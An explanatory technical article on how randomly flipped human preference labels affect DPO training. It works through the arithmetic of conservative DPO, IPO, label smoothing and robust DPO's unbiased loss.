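# Learning from randomly flipped preference labels: corrected losses and their guarantees

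## What does it mean for a preference label to be flipped?

Developers often finish training a language model on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and that choice is stored as a preference label. Some stored labels are reversed because the annotator misread the question, clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention. Research on randomly flipped preference labels studies how to train a model when every label has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being reversed, and what can be proved about the result. Most of the proposed methods use a corrected loss function, which is a training objective that includes the flip rate. The two best-known, conservative DPO and robust DPO, modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons.

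Calling a label flipped assumes there was an unflipped one, so the definition has to start with how people choose when nothing goes wrong.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The usual account of choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

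p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. People in this model sometimes pick the worse answer, but less often as the gap grows.

The developer wants a policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers, that earns high reward without drifting far from a starting model, the reference policy π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over the standard way of writing this, which is to maximize

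E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β > 0 sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing Z(x) is infeasible in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. Older pipelines avoided computing it by training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it.

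Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around instead. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel and p depends on the policies alone. Now put the policy in training, π, where π_opt stood, and write y_w for the answer labelled better and y_l for the other. The margin is

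m = β · [log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))],

and the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m), the negative log-likelihood of the label. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other has a margin of 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14 and a loss of 0.63.

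This works even when clean labels for the same pair disagree. Suppose many people label one pair and y₁ wins a fraction p of the time. If m is the margin in favour of y₁, the average loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), and its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The loss is therefore smallest when σ(m), the policy's implied probability that y₁ is preferred, equals p. Occasional votes for the worse answer are useful because their frequency indicates how large the reward gap is, and without them the best margin would be infinite.

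### The flip model

A flip happens after the choice. In the model that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt, a person produces a clean label, and then with probability ε < 1/2 something reverses it before the learner sees it. The chance of reversal is the same for every prompt, every pair of answers and every annotator. (Real flip rates may vary from pair to pair, and an adversary could choose the flips outright; the uniform model excludes both.)

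An answer can now win the recorded comparison in two ways. Either it won and the label survived, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or it lost and the label flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding these gives the observed preference probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Rearranging the same equation gives q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), so flips shrink every preference probability's distance from 1/2 by the same factor, 1 − 2ε.

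| Clean probability p | q at ε = 0.1 | q at ε = 0.2 | q at ε = 0.3 | q at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The better answer is still favoured in every column, but q cannot exceed 1 − ε, however strong the clean preference. At ε = 1/2 the labels carry no information. When ε is below 1/2, anyone who knows it can correct for the flips on average with p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

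The flip rate ε is hard to know because the win frequency on a single pair doesn't determine it. An answer that wins 74% of recorded comparisons might have p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, or p = 0.74 and no flips. Determining ε therefore requires information from outside the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

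Preference data needs only one flip rate, whereas ordinary classification often needs two. In a spam filter's training set, for example, spam may be marked as good mail more often than the reverse. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that with a pair of answers, the "class" is only which answer comes first, and swapping the two changes it. One rate is therefore enough if position has no influence of its own, or if someone shuffles the order so that the two error rates average out. Position can influence automated judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), swapping the order of deliberately similar answers left GPT-4's verdict unchanged in 65% of cases and Claude-v1's in 24%.

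The algebra predates language models. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a survey technique that deliberately introduces flips. The respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight, and the result determines whether they answer "do you belong to the sensitive group?" or its opposite. No single answer reveals whether the respondent belongs to the group, but the interviewer knows the spinner's odds and can use the inversion above to estimate the group's share of the population. In 2013 Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues applied the idea to classification with noisy labels, building losses whose average over random label errors equals the loss on clean labels. Robust DPO applies that construction to preferences. Unlike Warner's interviewer, the learner in these later settings isn't told the probability of a flip.

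Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced an allowance for human error into preference learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate, even when the difference in reward is extreme. A random answer is right half the time, so the observed probability is 0.9p + 0.05, which is the flip formula with ε = 0.05. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the worse clip 0.25% of the time when the reward gap is 6. With ε = 0.05, they prefer it 5.2% of the time, and the rate stays above 5% however large the gap.

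### Chance, error and disagreement

People use "noise" for at least three different things in preference data, and a flip is only one of them.

Much of what looks like error in preference labels is randomness that is present before any label is flipped. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward, formed 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and drew a Bradley-Terry label for each pair. No labels were flipped, but 33.6% of them favoured the answer with the lower reward, because the two answers in many pairs had similar rewards.

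Adding flips to such data only slightly raises the share of labels that go against the higher reward. If that share is u among clean labels, it becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)u with flips. A flip rate of 10% raises it from 33.6% to 36.9%, since some flips reverse labels that already went against the higher reward. So even a researcher who knew the true reward could not read ε directly from the share of labels that contradict it.

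Papers define clean labels differently, which makes their noise rates hard to compare. Liang and colleagues at one point define the clean label as the one favoring the answer more likely to be preferred, so any Bradley-Terry label that favors the other answer counts as noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) distinguishes "mislabeled" data, in which labels flip with probability ε, from "uncertain" data, in which the probability of each label is σ of the reward gap divided by a constant ω. With ω = 1, uncertain data is Bradley-Terry data, which counts as clean under the definition used here.

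The distinction between random flips and reward-dependent chance matters for a corrected loss, because the correction removes the effect of flips and exaggerates every preference when the labels contain none. For example, if an answer wins 70% of the time without any flips, the inversion formula with ε = 0.336 gives an impossible "clean" probability of 1.11. The distinction may not matter for plain DPO scored by win rate. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train models on labels that disagreed with a reference reward, either through random flips or through chance that depended on the reward. At equal rates of disagreement, they found no significant difference in the harm.

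Lasting disagreement between people can produce the same distribution of labels as random flipping. Suppose 80% of annotators share one set of tastes and the other 20% have exactly opposite ones. A label from a randomly chosen annotator then favours y₁ with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is the flip formula with ε = 0.2. With one anonymous label per pair, no method can distinguish this population from one in which everyone shares the majority's tastes but mislabels 20% of the time. Correcting for a 20% flip rate would recover the majority's preferences and treat the minority's as errors. Asking the same people again would help, because tastes persist and mistakes occur independently each time.

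Real annotators do seem to disagree in this lasting way, judging from the content of their disputes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs, leaving out pairs with nothing stronger than slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five, the figure was 24%. The share of disputed pairs grows with the number of annotators. If four annotators have the same clean choice on every pair, a flip rate of 10% would still make them disagree on 34% of pairs. The counts alone are therefore compatible with modest carelessness and no difference in taste.

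The content of the disputes is evidence against that reading. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of them by cause and found that more than 75% involved factors such as the length or complexity of an answer, or a prompt open to several interpretations. Differences over length came up in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which separates annotation error from what it calls human label variation, cites fewer than 25% of such cases as pure error. That is probably about right, but a plausible reason identified afterwards may not be the one the annotator had in mind. The researchers who sorted the disputes also agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

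### Where "20 to 40 percent" comes from

Papers on this subject often open with the claim that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. Gao and colleagues give this figure in their abstract, and Liang and colleagues repeat it as the noise level that "many recent studies" observed. Most entries in Gao and colleagues' supporting table concern preferences from AI judges and reward models, and range from 15% to a little over 41%. They describe the only entry for human annotators, 19–37%, as noise in crowd workers' labels and credit it to Zheng and colleagues.

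Zheng and colleagues had 58 people compare chatbot answers and computed how often two of them agreed on the same question. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than crowd workers. Agreement was 81% excluding ties and 63% including them. The quoted 19% and 37% are therefore rates of disagreement, not error rates. The 37% includes cases where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner, although neither reversed a preference.

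The agreement rate still puts an upper limit on ε. Two people who label a pair independently disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Since q lies between ε and 1 − ε, the disagreement rate is at least 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this lower bound equal to 19% gives ε ≈ 0.106, so if the flip model holds, the flip rate among those graduate students was at most about 11%. It may have been zero, because pairs with p = 0.9 produce 18% disagreement with no flips.

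Having the same person label the same pair twice removes differences of taste and is the closest thing to a direct measurement of flipping, but it is rarely done. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal history, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

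A 32% rate of change corresponds to a flip rate of at most 20% by the calculation above. Some of the change must be ordinary Bradley-Terry chance. The gap between strong and slight preferences suggests this too, since uniform flips alone would affect both equally. But with 46 strong and 29 slight judgments from ten people, a gap of 15 points could easily be luck. Participants who remembered their first answers would also have seemed more consistent than they were.

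Other published rates come from software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained classifier's predictions, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. The SHP figure cannot be a flip rate. If a share ε of labels is flipped, a predictor without information about which ones will disagree with at least a share ε of the labels, but the table in Gao and colleagues' paper has a reward model disagreeing with only 26.3% of SHP's. A likely cause of the high figure is that Pan and colleagues work with single answers rather than pairs. An answer can be better than one alternative and worse than another, so a classifier that is not given the alternative will contradict many correct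 labels.

Comparing labels with known rewards can also mislead. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. Random labels would contradict it about 50% of the time, and the flip model does not cover rates above that. The simplest explanation is that the people were judging something other than what the reward function scores, although the paper treats the figures as label noise.

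Sometimes there may be no clean label to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and make up preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If such answers were coin tosses, they would fit the flip model, because p would be 1/2 and flips would leave it there. But in two datasets of human ratings, they found that the inconsistency had a direction. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Uniform flips at any rate ε below 1/2 shrink a majority but, given enough labels, never overturn it, so they can't describe errors of this kind.

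## What do random flips do to DPO, and does conservative DPO undo it?

Plain DPO treats every recorded label as clean. If people compare the same pair many times, it therefore fits the observed preference probability q instead of the clean probability p. The margin m in favour of y₁ then settles where σ(m) = q, which gives

m = logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)).

With clean labels, the margin would be logit(p), which is the true reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Random flips shrink the margin but keep its sign, because q is above one half exactly when p is, so the better answer still ranks higher. For example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed probability q is 0.74, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

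How much this matters depends on β, because the trained policy multiplies the reference odds of y₁ against y₂ by e^(m/β). Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability. With β = 1, the trained policy favours y₁ by 9 to 1 on clean labels and by 2.8 to 1 on labels with random flips. With β = 0.1, the odds are 3.5 billion to 1 and 35,000 to 1, a difference nobody would notice by sampling. At that β, the damage is noticeable when the two rewards are close. For a reward gap of 0.1, flips cut the odds from 2.7 to 1 to 1.8 to 1.

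When the true preference probability p is near 1/2, random flips multiply the margin by about 1 − 2ε, because the logit is almost linear there. A developer could restore the margin by multiplying β by the same factor. Margins for strong preferences shrink more, so no single change to β corrects both. The preference probability after flips, q, never exceeds 1 − ε, so the margin never exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2, however large the reward gap.

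Because the shrinkage is uneven, the order of two answers is sure to be preserved only if people compared them directly. For example, four answers A, B, C and D have rewards 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, many times each. On clean labels, DPO puts A above D by 4 and B above D by 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, so A comes first. With a flip rate of 20%, the gap of 4 shrinks to 1.32 and each gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.80. B is now above D by 1.61, so the policy raises B more than A. More labels would not help, because the policy already fits the noisy preference rates exactly.

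### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the original DPO paper, proposed a remedy in a short note in 2023. If a label is wrong with probability ε, the note reasons, the model shouldn't treat it as certain. It should aim for a probability of 1 − ε that the answer labelled better really is better. Mitchell named the resulting loss conservative DPO, or cDPO:

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

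This technique is called label smoothing in classification. Developers had used it for years, mostly to stop image and translation models from becoming overconfident, before anyone applied it to preferences. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used preference-training library describes a single setting for the assumed flip probability, between 0 and 0.5. The default is 0, which is plain DPO.

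A little algebra shows what the smoothing adds. Since σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), the second logarithm differs from the first by exactly m, and the whole loss becomes

−log σ(m) + εm.

The conservative DPO loss is therefore the DPO loss plus a penalty of ε times the margin. ε is the same for every pair, whether its label is right or wrong.

Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same loss from the likelihood of the flipped labels. If the policy's implied probability for the answer labelled better is σ(m), the probability of recording that label after flips is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The exact negative log-likelihood is then

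−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

By Jensen's inequality, the negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the bracket therefore gives an upper bound, which is the cDPO loss. cDPO approximates maximum likelihood near m = 0, because both losses equal log 2 at m = 0. The losses separate quickly as m grows. At ε = 0.2 and m = 3, the exact loss is 0.26 and the bound is 0.65. For larger m, the exact loss levels off at −log(1 − ε), about 0.22, while the bound rises without limit.

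The gap matters because the two losses have different minima. On a pair compared many times, the exact likelihood is greatest when ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m) = q, and this happens at σ(m) = p, the clean probability. (Training on the exact likelihood is the forward correction.) The cDPO loss puts weight 1 − ε on a share q of the labels and weight ε on the rest, so its minimum is at

σ(m) = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

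That is the formula for flipping labels, applied to labels already flipped. Conservative DPO therefore gives the same result as plain DPO on labels flipped a second time at the same rate. Two rounds of flips at rate ε are equivalent to one round at rate 2ε(1 − ε), so a 20% flip rate acts like 32%. In the running example, the target is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644, and the margin, already down from 2.20 to 1.05, falls again to 0.59.

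| Clean probability p | Margin from clean labels | DPO, ε = 0.2 | cDPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

With plenty of labels per pair, cDPO moves every margin further from its clean value than plain DPO does, so it doesn't undo the flips. To undo them, a loss has to subtract the reversed-label term that cDPO adds, as robust DPO's unbiased loss does.

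### When each pair has one label

The comparison changes when each pair has only one label, as in most preference datasets. The observed win frequency is then 1 or 0, and the DPO loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows, so its minimum is at an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens at every value of β. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference, therefore has no effect on where training ends. Collecting a few labels per pair may not help much. If p = 0.8, three clean comparisons all favour the better answer 51% of the time, and the optimal policy then gives the other answer probability zero.

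They demonstrated the effect with three possible answers, a policy with one adjustable number per answer, and a dataset containing each pair once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the answer that won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that older pipelines suffer less because a separately trained reward model tends to underfit, which keeps its rewards finite.

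DPO pushes the margin m toward infinity on every label, and flips make this worse because some of those labels are wrong. Conservative DPO stops at σ(m) = 1 − ε, which is a margin of 1.39 at ε = 0.2 and 2.20 at ε = 0.1. Past that point, the penalty εm grows faster than −log σ(m) falls, so the gradient pushes the margin back down. A model that memorizes a wrong label under conservative DPO therefore prefers the wrong response by a limited margin.

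That limit can still allow a large change. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about a million. Developers also rarely train until margins diverge. They usually stop after one to three passes over the data, which limits the margin without requiring an estimate of ε.

cDPO also does not single out the wrong labels. Each label influences the policy in proportion to a weight, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO weight is the DPO weight minus ε. Suppose that, partway through training, the policy favours the better answer of a pair by a margin of 1. Under DPO, a correct label for that pair has weight 0.27 and a flipped one has weight 0.73. With ε = 0.2, cDPO reduces these to 0.07 and 0.53, so the flipped label goes from 2.7 times the influence of the correct one to 7.7 times. Smoothing protects against wrong labels by stopping the margin's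 growth early, but until then it makes them more influential relative to correct ones.

A result from classification also favours smoothing when labels are scarce. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) considers an example with l noisy labels and a model powerful enough to memorize them. It gives a lower bound on the probability that memorizing the loss-corrected label produces more error than memorizing the noisy ones. At a 20% flip rate, the bound is about 14% for four labels and 2.4% for ten. With a single label, a corrected loss memorizes it whether it is right or wrong, while smoothing can still soften the mistake somewhat. The paper therefore recommends smoothing as the safe choice when l is small. The theorem assumes that each example has one true label, so it covers flipped labels but not the randomness of preferences under the Bradley-Terry model.

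A language model is between these extremes. It trains on each pair once, but its parameters are shared, so thousands of similar comparisons can act like repeated labels on one pair. The second shrinkage applies more when the model generalizes across these comparisons, while the finite stopping point helps more when it memorizes them.

### The comparison with IPO

Mitchell's note also relates cDPO to IPO (identity preference optimization), the method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a cure for infinite margins. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. If h is the difference in log-ratio between the two answers, so that m = βh, the IPO loss on one label is

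(h − 1/(2β))².

(Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β.) The IPO loss has its minimum at h = 1/(2β), or m = 1/2. Conservative DPO (cDPO) has its minimum at h = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). On a single label, both methods raise the preferred answer relative to the other until the log-ratio difference h reaches a fixed value, which is inversely proportional to β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, that value is 13.9 for cDPO and 5 for IPO. The two values are equal when ε is about 0.38, so by this measure IPO is as conservative as cDPO with a very high assumed flip rate.

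The gradient of a label's loss with respect to the margin is bounded under cDPO, but under IPO it grows in proportion to the margin's distance from its target. When a flipped label contradicts the policy by a margin of 5, this gradient is 2.6 times as large as at the start of training under cDPO with ε = 0.2, and 11 times as large under IPO. A confident policy that meets a wrong label late in training is therefore more exposed under IPO.

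On repeated labels IPO has an advantage that neither DPO nor cDPO shares. Averaging the squared loss over a share q of wins and 1 − q of losses puts the minimum at m = q − 1/2. Substituting the flip formula gives

m = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

The only effect of flips is to multiply the target by 1 − 2ε. The target falls from 0.40 to 0.24 in the running example and from 0.10 to 0.06 when p = 0.6, a 40% reduction in both cases.

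The rescaling holds for whole policies too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the two answers in each pair come independently from the same distribution, IPO's optimal log-ratio difference is 1/β times the difference in the answers' average win rates. Flips multiply every difference in win rate by 1 − 2ε. Given enough data, training on flipped labels with penalty β therefore produces the same policy as training on clean labels with penalty β/(1 − 2ε). At a 20% flip rate, β = 0.06 on flipped labels is equivalent to β = 0.1 on clean ones. Tuning β against a trustworthy measure of quality would make this correction without knowing ε.

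IPO achieves this by using a target that depends on win rates rather than directly on the reward gap, so gaps of 4 and 8 give almost the same target even on clean labels. In the example with four answers and three chosen comparisons, IPO would rank B above A even without flips. Flips don't add to that error, but the simple rescaling is most useful to a developer who is content with win rates as the goal.

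### Label smoothing in image classification

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues studied the conflict between these two views of smoothing in image classification before cDPO existed. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020), they compared smoothing with backward correction, the unbiased construction that robust DPO later adapted. With L classes, smoothing moves a weight α from the recorded label to a uniform mixture of all L labels. For two classes and α = 2ε, this is exactly the cDPO weighting. They noticed that smoothing adds a multiple of the average loss over all classes, while backward correction subtracts one. In theory, then, the two methods have opposite effects, and only backward correction recovers the clean probabilities.

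They then trained networks on standard image datasets after replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. Smoothing still helped. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on clean test images from 70.9% to 71.6% at α = 0.2, though accuracy fell slightly below 70.9% at α = 0.6. Forward correction reached 73.4%. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, smoothing was often competitive with loss correction, but the best results overall came from loss correction with a high α. Backward correction did worse than no correction when α was small.

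The clearest evidence that smoothing reduces memorizing is how the network classifies mislabelled training images. Without smoothing, a network trained on CIFAR-100 assigned 17.9% of these images to their wrong recorded class and 39.9% to their true class. With α = 0.2, the figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%. Lukasik and colleagues explain the benefit as a form of shrinkage, similar to a penalty on large weights, which would make smoothing a regularizer rather than the noise correction it resembles.

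There are two reasons to expect less from smoothing in preference learning. First, random errors among 100 classes are spread over many wrong labels, whereas a preference label has only one wrong value, so every flip produces the same error. Second, classification accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, whereas DPO converts the size of the margin into a change in the policy. In these experiments, smoothing slightly reduced calibration error, the typical distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.111 to 0.108 at α = 0.1, but raised it to 0.156 at α = 0.2. The loss corrections did worse still at α = 0.2, with errors of 0.165 for forward and 0.266 for backward.

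In the CIFAR experiments, all the methods improved when α was set well above the true noise rate, which is hard to reconcile with reading α as a flip rate.

### How much smoothing is best?

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, propose a way to choose the smoothing weight that may explain why the best weight can exceed ε. They treat the label on a pair as giving a noisy estimate of the gradient averaged over infinitely many labels. Without smoothing, the estimate is unbiased but varies greatly between labels. With a weight of 1/2, the estimate no longer depends on the label, so it has no variance but also no information. The expected squared error is smallest at a weight of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the label favors a given response. This weight is 0.18 for p = 0.9 and 0.5 for p = 0.5.

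This calculation assumes clean labels, so smoothing helps even without flips, because a single draw from the Bradley-Terry model is a poor estimate of p. With flips, the optimal weight becomes p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), the probability that a fresh clean label would disagree with the recorded one. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this weight is 0.31. A developer who has one label per pair and knows the flip rate exactly should therefore smooth by more than ε.

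By the same arithmetic, the advantage soon disappears as a pair gets more labels. For p = 0.9 and no flips, smoothing by 0.18 cuts the squared error of a single label from 0.090 to 0.058. Smoothing reduces variance, which repeated labels would average out anyway, but it adds a bias of 0.144 to the target probability, which they don't remove. Smoothing is still slightly more accurate with two labels on the pair, but it is less accurate with three, and the gap grows with each additional label.

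The optimal weight depends on p, which is unknown, so Huang and colleagues estimate it during training. Their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, groups pairs by how strongly the current policy prefers one answer. It sets each group's smoothing weight to the fraction of recorded labels that contradict the policy's preference. Training already computes the quantities this requires. In simulated logistic regressions, where the true p was known, smoothing by the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing.

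The method cannot distinguish a flip from an ordinary Bradley-Terry upset, so it smooths for both. Huang and colleagues derive the policy's implied probability in the limit of unlimited data. On clean labels with p = 0.9, it is 0.82 instead of 0.9. Putting q = 0.74 into their formula gives 0.62, a margin of 0.47, which is even smaller than the 0.59 that cDPO reaches with the true flip rate. They present this caution as a way to stabilize training. It helps against memorizing, but as a correction for flips it moves the margin in the wrong direction, as cDPO does. More recent work has moved towards judging labels individually. *RE-PO*, for example, infers the probability that each label is correct.

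### When plain DPO gets the order right anyway

If the goal is only to pick the better of two answers, the shrunken margins may not matter, and plain DPO may need no correction. Im and Li prove a result of this kind. They measure risk as the share of new pairs on which the trained model's margin is zero or has the wrong sign. Their result also covers other losses, including IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). They analyze the model after a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so infinite margins never arise. Most theory instead describes a model at the minimum of its loss.

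The analysis makes a strong assumption about the data. The model represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of d numbers, and the embeddings form two clusters on a sphere. In one cluster the preferred response is always a fixed token, such as "yes", and in the other it is always the opposite token. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere. The parameter γ sets how tightly the clusters concentrate around their centres, and an angle sets how far apart the centres are. Because the cluster fully determines the clean label, any label that disagrees with its cluster's preferred token must have been flipped.

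For N training examples and clusters far enough apart, the theorem says that, with high probability, the risk is at most

c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, as long as the flip rate is no higher than

1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)).

The risk bound holds when the flip rate ε is below the threshold, and the bound does not include ε. Above the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, and the expected risk rises almost linearly to one half as ε approaches one half.

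The first training step shows why a threshold is plausible. All margins start at zero, so every example has equal weight, and the update is an average of embeddings with signs set by the labels. Flips multiply the expected value of that average by 1 − 2ε, which makes it smaller but doesn't change its direction. A smaller step in the right direction still separates the clusters. Flips become a problem when 1 − 2ε is so small that sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N, can change the direction of the update.

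However, the guarantee covers flip rates near one half only when there is a lot of data. The constant in the theorem's threshold is unspecified, but if it and γ were both 1, the guarantee would cover flip rates up to about 1% with 200 examples, 32% with 2,000 and 43% with 20,000. For less concentrated clusters, Im and Li find that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The risk bound is also sensitive to γ. At d = 512, the exponential factor is about 0.00004 for γ = 1/2 but 0.47 for γ = 1/8, where the bound guarantees very little.

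To see whether real embeddings fit the assumption, they examined embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that a model with a given trait would or wouldn't endorse. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1%, which supports the assumption that they lie roughly on a sphere. The average cosine similarity between an embedding and its cluster's centre was 0.96, where 1 means identical direction. That is weaker support, because embeddings that all point roughly the same way would produce a similarity this high whether or not the two clusters were distinct.

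They then trained the whole model for two epochs with each of the three losses, at flip rates from 0 to 50%, and averaged the results over ten runs. One dataset concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and its cluster centres were 5.1 apart. The other concerned a willingness to make acausal trades, meaning bargains between parties that cannot communicate, and its centres were 18.3 apart. As the theory predicts, accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate on the second dataset than on the first before declining steadily. The pattern held across models. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had the widest separation on both datasets and was the most robust, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the narrowest and was the least robust.

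Sorting statements into two clusters is much easier than judging open-ended answers, which differ from one prompt to the next and often have similar rewards. The threshold is probably optimistic for ordinary preference data, where many labels already favour the worse answer by chance before any flip. The accuracy curves also don't measure margins, since a policy that orders every pair correctly with half the right margin has zero risk by this measure. Im and Li leave the corrected losses to future work, so their experiments don't show whether cDPO would have moved the point at which accuracy starts to fall.

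## How does the unbiased loss of robust DPO work?

Conservative DPO moves margins in the wrong direction because it adds a fraction of the loss on the reversed label. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts that fraction instead. With the right flip rate and many labels per pair, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flips and restores the policy's implied preference probability to its clean value, p.

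### Building a loss that cancels the flips

The DPO loss at margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). The aim is a loss that the learner can compute from the recorded label and whose average over the possible flip equals the DPO loss on the clean label. The learner can compute the loss on both the recorded label, ℓ(m), and its reverse, ℓ(−m), so a natural candidate is a weighted sum aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m).

Suppose the clean label has margin m. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the mixture is aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m). With probability ε the label flips, the margin changes sign, and the mixture becomes aℓ(−m) + bℓ(m). The average equals ℓ(m) for every m only if

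(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

These equations have one solution, a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To confirm that it is unbiased, average the numerator over no flip and flip:

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m).

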